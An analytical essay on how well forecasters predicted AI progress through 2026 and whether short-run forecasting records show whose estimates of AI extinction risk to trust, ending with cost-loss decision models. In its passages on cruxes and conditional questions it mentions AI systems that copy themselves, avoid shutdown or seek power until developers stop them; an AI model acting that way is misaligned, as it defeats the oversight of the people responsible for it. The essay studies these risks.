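Not all forecasts for 2026 underestimated AI progress. In January, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gave AI about an 80% chance of doing each of five tasks by the end of the year, and about a 20% chance of doing each of five harder ones. By mid-August AI had done two of the easier tasks: playing a Pokémon game as well as a ten-year-old, and solving the hardest problem in that year's mathematical olympiad. It had probably done a third, making a simple but saleable computer game. It had arguably done only one of the harder tasks, the one in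 mathematics, and was nowhere near doing another, organising a wedding for 100 guests.

The forecaster concluded that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than expected. But if the forecast's probabilities were well calibrated, we would expect AI to do about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by December, and in August the count was not far from that. The probabilities may turn out to be about right, even though the forecaster felt that progress had outpaced them.

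Todd and most of the cautious forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on GDP and employment by now.

### Mathematics

Forecasters did worst on mathematical research. Todd reports that the median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey expected AI to take until about 2054 to solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous problems that each carry a $1 million prize. AI seems to have solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had also solved hundreds of other open problems.

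Better-informed forecasters were almost as surprised. LEAP's median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2030, according to AIgazine, and Murphy and colleagues report 60% by 2040. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027. Alexander (2026) recalls in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, leading human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would do it that year.

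These numbers are closer than they seem. If we assume a constant chance of success each year, the researchers' date of 2054 implies about a 4% chance of a solution by September 2026, close to the 5% and 7% that other people gave for slightly different periods. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so this one success can't show that any of the forecasts was unreasonable. But the hundreds of other solutions make bad luck a less convincing explanation, because they indicate a general jump in ability rather than one lucky proof.

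Todd had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. In October 2026, a test called First Proof measured the ability to have new ideas more directly. Its organisers gave five AI systems ten research problems and 24 hours without human help, and 30 expert reviewers graded the answers. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine problems and that every problem was solved by at least one system. But a third of the best system's answers got negative average scores for exposition.

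One of AI Impacts' old milestones was proving theorems good enough for a top mathematics journal. The median date was 2066 in the 2016 survey and 2037 in the 2022 survey. AI reached the milestone in 2026 if judged on the mathematics alone, though its weak writing leaves some room for argument. The 2016 group's record therefore looked unbiased partly because Alexander checked it in 2023, before anyone could show that 2066 was far too late.

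A few people did predict AI's rapid progress in mathematics. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who did so in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's prediction "pure fantasy".

### *AI 2027* and the company leaders

*AI 2027* described faster progress than almost any other well-known forecast, and its authors have graded it repeatedly. They compare the progress on each measure with the progress predicted in the scenario for that date, so a pace of 100% means exactly on schedule. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) put the overall pace at about 65% in February 2026. They raised this to about 75% in July as more data came in. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put it at 70–90% in August.

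The overall figure of 65% is an average over categories. The mean of the individual predictions was 75%, and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought those two were worse indicators, so they used the category average, which was the least favorable to their scenario.

The scenario's biggest miss on a benchmark was SWE-Bench Verified. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. AI Digest's respondents also overestimated scores on this test. OpenAI's market value grew more slowly than in the scenario, reaching $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June. But revenue grew faster. OpenAI was making about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, against a predicted $18 billion, and the gap then widened. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026,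 when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion by Todd's figures.

A mistake in publishing a forecast can greatly change how accurate it appears, as the score for time horizons shows. Measured at 80% success, horizons grew at 104% of the pace in a central run of the April 2025 forecasting model. They grew at only 66% of the pace in the published graph, which contained an error and showed a much steeper curve.

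Progress at 70–90% of the predicted speed makes the scenario quite accurate for a forecast of its kind, and Todd calls it one of the most accurate. The scenario was also faster than its authors' median expectations, so progress could be slower than the scenario and still faster than they expected. Their later revisions suggest that it was. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that, in the first quarter of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, it was November 2027.

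In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would put AI's contribution five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their models had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance. METR's estimate is less certain than a benchmark score, since METR would not have been surprised by a true figure anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. If the estimate is about right, progress sped up more than even the people best known for predicting fast progress expected.

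Company leaders have a worse reputation as forecasters, and a simple count of correct and missed predictions supports it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Three of the misses came from company leaders. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The fourth was the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. The one correct prediction was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad.

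Five predictions chosen for being attention-grabbing are a poor sample, and this kind of count treats a prediction that comes true six months late as one that never did. Todd looked at the delay instead and found the leaders only slightly too optimistic. He thinks someone who expected whatever they promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. That may be a long wait for a customer or an investor, but it is a smaller error than the LEAP panel's on LiveCodeBench Pro or the researchers' on mathematics.

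Whether Altman's forecast was wrong also depends on what "joining the workforce" means. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would function more like employees in 2025, and Lifland and Kokotajlo graded that passage as fairly accurate. They were grading their own work, and the Ledger was grading a vague phrase, so neither verdict is decisive. A forecast that gave a percentage of code or a number of users would have been easier to grade.

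### AI systems as forecasters

In late 2025, experts on forecasting still disagreed widely about when AI would match the best human forecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that Nate Silver predicted it would take 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. Cowen's prediction was much more accurate.

By July 2026, the accuracy of several AI systems on ForecastBench was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, which no AI system had done before. But the institute had last collected superforecasters'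 predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the matter, disputes the result in *Not So Fast*. It objects that some of the "market" questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, can be answered with just a good database. It also suspects that AI systems copy the market price. That suspicion is hard to dismiss. *The copier line* found that, of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench, 442 did worse than if they had repeated the market prices they saw before answering, and none did better by more than luck could explain. The superforecasters didn't either, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the test than for the humans.

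Metaculus runs a more direct contest, in which ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions at the same time. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed by 20 points per question. Ben Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that they trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 that summer. A gap as small as 0.26 could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. The bots also varied a lot in quality, and a team of all 274 trailed by 12 points.

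Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, describes changing his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, largely because an AI system can do in half an hour the research that would take him a week. For one question, an agent read election results in Amharic. De Neufville works with the company that built the agent, but he also warns that tournament standings are more like exhibition results than strict head-to-head tests.

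Forecasters who are skilled at general questions have not shown the same skill on questions about AI. The 5% forecast for a Millennium problem came from both people and AI systems, and Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. AI systems learn from what people have written and rely heavily on past frequencies, so they may well share people's errors on a subject where the past has been a poor guide.

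Human crowds have found AI hard to forecast. By 2023, Metaculus users had made scored predictions on 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI. Alexander reports that the forecaster Vasco Grilo found they beat a simple formula based on past frequencies by 1.25 points across all questions, but by only 0.88 on the AI questions. The AI questions may just have been harder.

### One surprise or many?

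Some of the experts Alexander spoke to in 2026 deny that anything is wrong with forecasts of AI. The record contains dozens of misses, and nearly all of them predicted slower progress than occurred. But counting each miss separately may exaggerate how badly people forecast, because a better language model tends to raise scores on many tests at once.

The 2022 researchers are the clearest case. AI reached nine milestones before their median dates, but these misses amount to roughly two errors, failing to foresee ChatGPT and failing to keep up with the news. ChatGPT reached five of the milestones when it came out three months after the survey, and the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. AI had already reached three others by the time of the survey. The ninth, writing a history essay, is also a task for a language model.

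The benchmarks in the other studies overlap too. Epoch AI notes that scores on FrontierMath and OSWorld correlate closely with scores on the other three tests in AI Digest's survey, perhaps because all five reflect a single underlying ability. LEAP's errors on mathematics, programming and time horizons could also share a cause, the faster trend that began in 2024.

Counting periods is fairer than counting questions. The 2022 forecasts from AI Impacts and the XPT both underestimated progress. AI Digest's respondents were about right on most benchmarks a little over two years later. LEAP's panellists underestimated progress in 2025 and again in spring 2026. Forecasters therefore underestimated progress in three periods and were nearly accurate in one, and no broad group greatly overestimated it in any period. If errors were equally likely in either direction, three would all fall on the same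 side one time in four, so the evidence of a lasting bias is suggestive but not overwhelming.

Two things make it stronger. First, a shared surprise excuses only forecasts made before it. In early 2025 it was reasonable to doubt that the faster trend would last, but by April 2026 the trend was two years old and LEAP's panellists had their own earlier misses to learn from. They raised their forecasts, but not by enough. In their defence, the model that exceeded their forecasts was above trend even for Anthropic. Second, AI Digest's respondents, LEAP's superforecasters and *AI 2027* all underestimated revenue. Revenue depends on customers and prices as well as on test scores, so it is at least partly separate evidence.

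The objection does much more damage to comparisons between groups. In the XPT, experts gave each of the four AI results a higher probability than superforecasters did. If those results were independent, the evidence that the experts' forecasts were better would be the product of the four ratios:

$$\frac{21.4}{9.3}\times\frac{25}{7.2}\times\frac{43.5}{20.1}\times\frac{8.6}{2.3}\approx 65$$

Odds of 65 to 1 would nearly settle the matter. But if all four results came from the same burst of progress, they should count as roughly one, which lowers the odds to between 2 and 4 to 1. That would show only that the experts were right once about how fast AI was moving.

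## Does a good short-run record show whose risk estimates to trust?

The XPT's AI experts underestimated AI progress somewhat less than its superforecasters did. This is a reason to trust the experts' 3% estimate for extinction by 2100 over the superforecasters' 0.38% only if people who forecast AI well over three years are also better at forecasting risk out to 2100.

A good short-run record shows whose risk estimates to trust only if skill at forecasting the next few years carries over to unprecedented events decades away. The accurate forecasters also have to disagree with the inaccurate ones about those events, because a track record can't help anyone choose between identical estimates.

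### Accuracy and risk estimates in the XPT

Once 38 of the XPT's questions had resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute sorted participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate.

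This makes a strong relationship unlikely, but the study could easily have missed a modest one. With only 38 questions, much of the difference between two people's scores is luck, which is unrelated to their views about 2100. Suppose the true correlation between skill and risk estimates is 0.3, and skill accounts for 30% of the variation in scores. We should then expect to see a correlation of $0.3 \times \sqrt{0.3}$, or about 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 100 participants. Correlations between the questions' outcomes make the problem worse.

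Combining subjects could also have hidden a relationship between accuracy and concern about AI, because the resolved questions were not all about AI. Someone who expects all technology to advance quickly would have done well on AI benchmarks and badly on hydrogen and carbon capture, so her overall score might look average. If the same outlook makes people worry about AI, overall scores would hide the link between that worry and accuracy on AI questions. Scoring the AI questions separately would avoid this, but there are only a handful.

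So the XPT gives no good reason to prefer either low or high risk estimates on grounds of accuracy. And not all forecasters with excellent records give low estimates. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the XPT results said Samotsvety and the Metaculus crowd had performed especially well in a yearly forecasting contest. Both gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The reader admitted that this was a tiny sample and that community ties might explain the higher estimates.

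### Predicting what other people think

XPT participants also predicted each other's forecasts, and skill at this, which the institute calls "intersubjective accuracy", did go with lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Consistent with this, Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range estimates.

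Perhaps people who predict others well have listened to them carefully and weighed their arguments. The earlier experiment on reciprocal scoring gives this some support, since paying people to predict superforecasters' forecasts made their own forecasts of ordinary events more accurate.

But the same pattern could appear even if nobody knew anything about AI. Suppose a group's median estimate of some risk is 1%, and each member assumes that other people are somewhat like herself, so her guess at the median falls halfway between her own estimate and 1%.

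| Own belief | Guess at the group's median | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.45 points |
| 1% | 1% | 0 |
| 20% | 10.5% | 9.5 points |

Probabilities can't go below zero, so when most people in a group give low estimates, only the worried members can be many percentage points from the median. They will look like poor judges of opinion whether or not they are right about AI. In a group with a median of 20%, someone whose estimate is 0.1% would look like the poor judge instead. Intersubjective accuracy may therefore mainly measure how typical someone's views are.

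Karger and colleagues also found that strong believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They suggest that participants looked for evidence to confirm their views, and did so more freely when the result was less likely to embarrass them. That is plausible, but a more charitable explanation is that someone who thinks AI will become dangerous only after it far surpasses humans has no reason to make unusual forecasts for the next few years. A passage that another reader quoted under the institute's announcement describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-run indicators between the participants most and least worried about AI. If both groups' theories lead to the same short-run forecasts, the accuracy of those forecasts can't show whose theory is better.

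### From fast progress to catastrophe

A more specific argument against the superforecasters' low figure is that it depended partly on mistaken doubts about AI progress. *The extinction tournament* quotes an account by Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the XPT and was more worried than most. He recalls that many superforecasters suspected recent progress was the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. Sceptics also pointed to technologies such as the internet, which had affected economic growth less than enthusiasts predicted. McCluskey guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century was about how powerful AI would become.

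The usual reply is that AI can progress quickly without killing everyone. For AI to cause extinction, someone has to build a system powerful enough to do it, the system has to act in a way that threatens humanity, and people have to fail to stop it. Fast progress is mainly evidence for the first.

After the tournament, the XPT's organisers asked superforecasters to suppose that AGI would exist by 2070. Their median estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.38% to 1%. Even on that assumption, their estimate was only a third of the experts' 3%. *The extinction tournament* concludes that participants disagreed mainly about whether AGI would cause a catastrophe, since most already expected AGI by 2100.

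That reply is strong but incomplete. AGI in 2030 would leave much less time for safety research than AGI in 2069, though both satisfy the supposition. A single habit of mind may also influence several of a forecaster's judgments. If she underestimated AI progress because she assumes that the world changes slowly, she may doubt that AI could kill everyone for the same reason. Her mistake about progress would then be some evidence against her other judgments.

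A rough calculation shows how much the record could matter. Suppose a reader starts by giving equal weight to the experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38%, for an average of about 1.7%. The XPT's AI results favour the experts by a ratio of roughly 2:1 to 4:1 if they count as a single surprise. If skill at forecasting progress carried over fully to forecasting extinction, her estimate should rise to between 2.1% and 2.5%. If there is only a one-in-four chance that it carries over, her estimate should rise to 1.8% or 1.9%. These changes are small compared with the eightfold difference between the two groups' estimates.

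Forecasters reacted very differently to the same news. In May 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the institute asked a few XPT participants whether they wanted to change their forecasts, and most did not. But the Metaculus estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later.

### Eight weeks of argument

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which it asked 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to find out why they disagreed. Participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", which are questions whose answers would change their estimates of the risk by 2100, and most of which would resolve by 2030. The institute published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). All the forecasts in the table are medians.

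| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 9 superforecasters, 2 experts | 11 experts |
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
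| When AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups hardly converged, and many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so the disagreement does not seem to come from a lack of understanding.

The near-term questions did little better. The median pair of opponents had risk estimates 22.7 percentage points apart. One of the best questions would narrow that gap by an expected 1.2 points, or about 5%, when it resolves in 2030. One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR, or a similar body, will find that AI has dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.

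A forecaster whose expected change is this small may still change her estimate a lot if an unlikely result occurs. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with the institute's research director, reports that the sceptics gave an alarming finding by METR about a 1% chance, but said it would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%. To be consistent, a sceptic with these views must lower her estimate to about 0.09% if METR finds nothing alarming. Her expected change is small because she thinks the alarming result is so unlikely. Even after a tenfold rise, her estimate would be far below the concerned group's 20%.

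Near-term economic effects and progress on many AI capabilities were not strong cruxes for either group. Most forecasters of AI have built their records on these subjects since 2022. So, by the participants' own account, learning who forecast them correctly would do little to settle the disagreement about catastrophe.

The two groups disagreed mainly about what happens later. They differed on how long AI will take to far surpass humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be difficult for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. Their risk estimates for the next thousand years were fairly close, but the concerned group expected most of the danger to come before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period.

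Some of the disagreement went beyond AI. The sceptics began by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group began with the many large mammals that died out after humans arrived, which suggests that a more intelligent newcomer is bad for everyone else. The concerned group was also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the institute's post disagreed about whether this counts against them. One argued that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with excellent forecasting records strongly suggests that this one is too. Another pointed out that anyone predicting a break with history has to explain how it would happen, while a sceptic can just say that it never has. The first reader is right that being harder to make doesn't make a case better. But treating the sceptics' verdict as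 strong evidence assumes that their records on ordinary questions make them good judges of the risk of extinction from AI, which is what the two sides dispute.

The study describes the two ends of the debate better than forecasters in general, because the organisers recruited people for their disagreement. They found the concerned group through the effective altruism community and staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The sceptics also put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group. Karger saw no evidence that participants would have agreed after 1,000 hours.

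### Which answers would change a forecaster's mind?

Some questions may reveal more about risk than the usual ones about AI progress do. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for such questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each interviewee estimated the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would substantially change that estimate and said by how much. The result was a "tree" of events leading towards or away from extinction. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions with precise resolution rules.

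The value of a question depends on how far each answer would move someone's estimate and how likely she thinks each answer is. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 10%. She gives one event a 1% chance and would raise her estimate to 50% if it happened. She gives another a 40% chance and would raise her estimate to 16%. To be coherent, she must drop to 9.6% if the first event doesn't happen and to 6% if the second doesn't. On average, the answer about the first event would move her estimate by 0.8 percentage points and the answer about the second by 4.8, so the second question is worth more to her, even though the first could move her estimate further.

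McCaslin and colleagues express a question's value as a percentage of what we would learn if an oracle told us whether AI will cause extinction, which is the most anyone could learn. They compared 13 of the new questions with ten popular ones from forecasting websites, using estimates from eight superforecasters. The table shows the five best new questions and four of the popular ones.

| Question | Source | Average value |
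|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | Interviews | 6.34% |
| AI disempowers many people through a country's administration | Interviews | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning, the method behind modern AI | Interviews | 1.68% |
| Developers have to stop an AI that seeks power | Interviews | 1.59% |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | Interviews | 1.37% |
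| Efforts to align superintelligent AI succeed | Websites | 0.28% |
| AI passes the Turing test set in a well-known bet | Websites | 0.27% |
| Machines match human intelligence | Websites | 0.14% |
| Governments restrict computing power | Websites | 0.13% |

Nine of the 13 new questions scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions resolving by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The question about administration would resolve "yes" if, for example, AI systems kept at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030.

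These superforecasters would learn almost nothing about extinction risk from finding out whether machines match human intelligence, so a forecaster's success on that question should hardly affect how much they trust her risk estimate. Revenue was more informative, and it is also the measure of progress that has most consistently exceeded forecasts. The most informative question was about AI killing large numbers of people, so the best evidence might come only after a disaster.

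Even that question had only 6% of the value of an oracle, and the scores are shaky. They come from eight people, some of whose answers took no more than a minute. The superforecasters were also predicting how they would change their own minds, and people don't always predict this correctly. The experts preferred somewhat different questions, about whether AI is aligned or how advanced it is. Most of them were very worried about AI, so the study can't show whether expertise or worry accounts for the difference.

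### Forecasts that took 25 years to score

Researchers have very few old forecasts they can use to check whether skill lasts for decades. Some of the best come from Philip Tetlock, whose research popularised superforecasting. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists and well-educated generalists how likely various countries were to become declared nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years. In 1997 he also asked about changes to national borders. The last forecasts came due in 2022, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024).

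*Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators, measured how well forecasters distinguished events that happened from events that didn't. The measure is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to an event that happened than to one that didn't, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.

| Forecasts | 5 years ahead | 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
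| Nuclear weapons, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Border changes, both groups | About 0.86 | About 0.75 |

On nuclear weapons, the specialists were more accurate than the generalists over both five and 25 years. They also raised fewer false alarms. When specialists put the chance of a country declaring itself a nuclear power above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. The specialists' lead over 25 years is the best evidence that a good record can remain informative for decades. But specialists in border disputes had no advantage over any period.

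Daniel Treisman, one of the commentators, suggests that expertise helps when events have causes regular enough for specialists to learn but not so obvious that everyone knows them. For example, a country needs money, technology and a motive to build a nuclear bomb, while borders change for many local reasons. Human extinction from AI may well have regular causes too, but there are no past cases to learn them from.

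In 1997, Tetlock also asked 34 people to estimate the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat, which is much closer to the question of AI extinction.

| Average forecast | Within 10 years | Within 25 years | Within 50 years | Within 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation specialists | 5% | 11% | 29% | 40% |
| Others | 13% | 18% | 30% | 42% |

No one used a nuclear weapon, so the specialists have the better record so far. But the two groups gave almost the same forecasts for 50 and 100 years, so Tetlock and colleagues conclude that knowing who forecast better cannot reduce the uncertainty about 2047 or 2097.

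A single event could also have reversed this record. If a nuclear war had broken out between 1997 and 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. Extinction caused by AI would likewise make the superforecasters' low estimates of that risk look worse than higher ones.

These results come from a small side project. Only 13 people took part in 1988, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The questions concerned slow changes that happened in roughly 12% to 23% of cases over 25 years. Forecasters could answer only in steps of ten percentage points and had to round anything below 5% down to zero, so 0.38% and 3% would both have become zero. The study therefore can't show whether anyone can tell such small probabilities apart.

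### What could 2030 settle?

The next group of XPT questions resolves in 2030, when researchers can compare the same people's accuracy over two periods. If those who did best on the questions that resolved by 2025 do no better than average in 2030, a short record will be a poor guide even eight years ahead. If they do well again, their skill will have lasted that long, though on questions about much more ordinary events than extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether the people who do best over five to eight years hold different views about existential risk.

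Some of the new questions go beyond benchmark scores and cover employment in rich countries, American spending on computer research and the share of American GDP that comes from software and information services. Others are unlikely to show whether experts or superforecasters are more accurate, because the two groups gave similar answers. Both predicted, for example, about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

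The question of whether Nick Bostrom will say that AGI exists could sharply separate the superforecasters from the experts, but only if the answer is yes. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%, so a "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only 1.09 to 1. A "yes" would also meet the condition under which superforecasters raised their estimate of extinction to 1%.

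Most of the adversarial collaboration's questions also resolve by 2030, and the answers will show which side had the better picture of the near future. The institute leaves open how much that should affect anyone's trust in their estimates for 2100. The answers will also test whether forecasters change their minds when they said they would, which nobody has yet checked. If METR reports an AI that can copy itself and avoid shutdown, the sceptics who promised to raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% will have to do so or explain why they haven't.

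## When is a forecast worth something to a decision-maker?

Knowing whether the experts' 3% or the superforecasters' 0.38% is closer to the truth would help a government only if the answer changed what it did. As Allan Murphy wrote, "Forecasts possess no intrinsic value" (quoted in Palmer and Richardson, *Decisions, decisions…!*, 2014). To work out when a forecast should change a decision, meteorologists have a simple model from 1922 called the cost-loss model.

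### The cost-loss model

Suppose someone may suffer a loss $L$ and can prevent it by paying a cost $C$ in advance.

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| Protect | $C$ | $C$ |
| Don't protect | $L$ | 0 |

If the event has probability $p$, going without protection costs $pL$ on average, while protection always costs $C$. So protection is cheaper on average when $pL > C$, or

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

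The action threshold is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would avoid. It was 20% for the health ministry that could spend 2 million to avoid a loss of 10 million.

Thresholds in real life are often much lower. *Predictability and economic value* lists estimates of 3% for drying raisins, 2–5% for protecting orchards, 1–12% for loading extra fuel onto aircraft and 12.5% for gritting winter roads. A fruit grower who doesn't expect frost may still protect her trees at a 3% chance of it, because she would lose much more from a frost than from a wasted night's work.

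Most protection is only partial. If it removes a fraction $r$ of the risk, it saves $rpL$ on average, so it is worth buying when

$$p > \frac{C}{rL}$$

If the ministry's protection would stop only half of attacks, its threshold would rise from 20% to 40%.

The model also gives a way to measure a forecaster's value to a particular user. Meteorologists compare her average expense $E$ when she uses the forecasts with two benchmarks. A user with no skill knows only how often the event happens, and either always protects or never does, whichever is cheaper. A user with perfect forecasts protects only when the event is coming. The relative value of the forecasts is

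$$V = \frac{E_{\text{no skill}} - E_{\text{forecasts}}}{E_{\text{no skill}} - E_{\text{perfect}}}$$

Perfect forecasts have a value of 1, and forecasts that save nothing have a value of 0.

Finley's tornado forecasts show how this differs from counting correct answers. Suppose that a tornado causes a loss of 100 and protection costs 5, for a threshold of 5%. Over his 2,803 forecasts, a user who never protected would lose 5,100 in the 51 tornadoes. One who followed Finley would pay 500 for his 100 warnings and lose 2,300 in the 23 tornadoes he missed, for a total of 2,800. Perfect forecasts would cost her 255. The value of Finley's forecasts to her is therefore

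$$V = \frac{5{,}100 - 2{,}800}{5{,}100 - 255} = 0.47$$

Someone who never forecast a tornado would have been right more often than Finley, but his forecasts would have had no value at all.

Finley's forecasts help only users with thresholds between about 0.9%, the share of his "no tornado" forecasts that tornadoes followed, and 28%, the share of his warnings that were right. If protection cost only 0.5, for example, a user would do better to protect every time, at a cost of about 1,400, than to follow Finley, at a cost of 2,350. As the CAWCR guide explains, value is highest for a user whose threshold equals the event's overall frequency, here 1.8%. Richardson shows that this highest value equals the score that Peirce proposed in 1884, which was 0.523 for Finley.

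Probability forecasts can help many more people than yes-or-no forecasts, because each user can apply her own threshold for acting. Richardson compared the two for five-day rain forecasts from a European weather centre. The yes-or-no forecast gave some users 40% of the value of a perfect forecast, but it was worthless to anyone with a threshold below 20% or above 60%. The probability forecast was worth more to all users and helped a much wider range of them. Wilks, another meteorologist, calls probabilities essential for separating the forecaster's role from the decision-maker's.

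### When does it matter who is right about extinction?

Suppose a government can pay 1 unit for a measure that would prevent AI from causing human extinction. The table shows what the government should do for three values of $L$. The figures in brackets are the expected losses without the measure.

| Loss | Threshold | If the risk is 0.38% | If the risk is 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | Don't protect (0.038) | Don't protect (0.3) |
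| 50 | 2% | Don't protect (0.19) | Protect (1.5) |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | Protect (38) | Protect (300) |

If the loss is either 10 or 10,000, which forecast is right doesn't affect what the government should do, so finding out has no value for this decision. If the loss is 50, the two forecasts lead to opposite decisions.

We can calculate how much the answer would be worth in that case. Suppose the government thinks each forecast is equally likely to be right. Without further information, its expected loss if it doesn't protect is

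$$0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 0.845$$

That is less than the 1 unit that protection costs, so it should not protect. If it could learn which forecast was right before deciding, it would protect only if the answer was 3%. Its expected expense would then be

$$0.5 \times 0.19 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.595$$

The information is worth the difference, 0.25, so the government should be willing to pay up to a quarter of the measure's cost to find out who is right. *The Efficient Use of an Imperfect Forecast* uses the same kind of reasoning to calculate the most a business should pay for a forecast that is sometimes wrong.

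Even weak evidence can change a decision when the threshold falls between the two forecasts. If the government gives the two forecasts even odds, its estimate is 1.69%. If the experts' better record on AI progress raised that estimate past the threshold to 2.1%, the government should choose protection. But it would gain only 0.06 units by switching, because the two options are almost equally good near the threshold.

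A loss of 50 times the cost can be realistic even for human extinction, because real measures remove only part of the risk and the comparison depends on $rL$, the part of the loss that a measure can prevent. Suppose extinction counts as a loss of 10,000 and a new inspection programme costs 1.

| Share of the risk that inspections remove | Threshold | Who should want inspections? |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | Someone who believes either forecast |
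| 0.5% | 2% | Only someone who believes 3% |
| 0.1% | 10% | Neither |

Two people who agree about the risk of extinction may still disagree about inspections because they disagree about how well inspections work. In this example, a tenfold mistake about $r$, the effectiveness of inspections, does as much damage as a tenfold mistake about the risk itself. Yet forecasters have published many estimates of the risk and far fewer of how much any particular measure would reduce it.

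### The Brier score as an average over users

The Brier score measures how much a forecast costs its users if their thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1. To see why, set $L = 1$, so that a user with threshold $t$ pays $t$ for protection. Everyone sees the same forecast $p$, and those with thresholds below $p$ protect themselves. A user's *regret* is how much more she pays than she would have with a perfect forecast.

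If the event happens, a perfect forecast would have led every user to protect and pay $t$. Users with thresholds below $p$ did that, so they have no regret. The others lost 1 instead of paying $t$, so their regret is $1-t$. The average over all thresholds is

$$\int_p^1 (1-t)\,dt = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}$$

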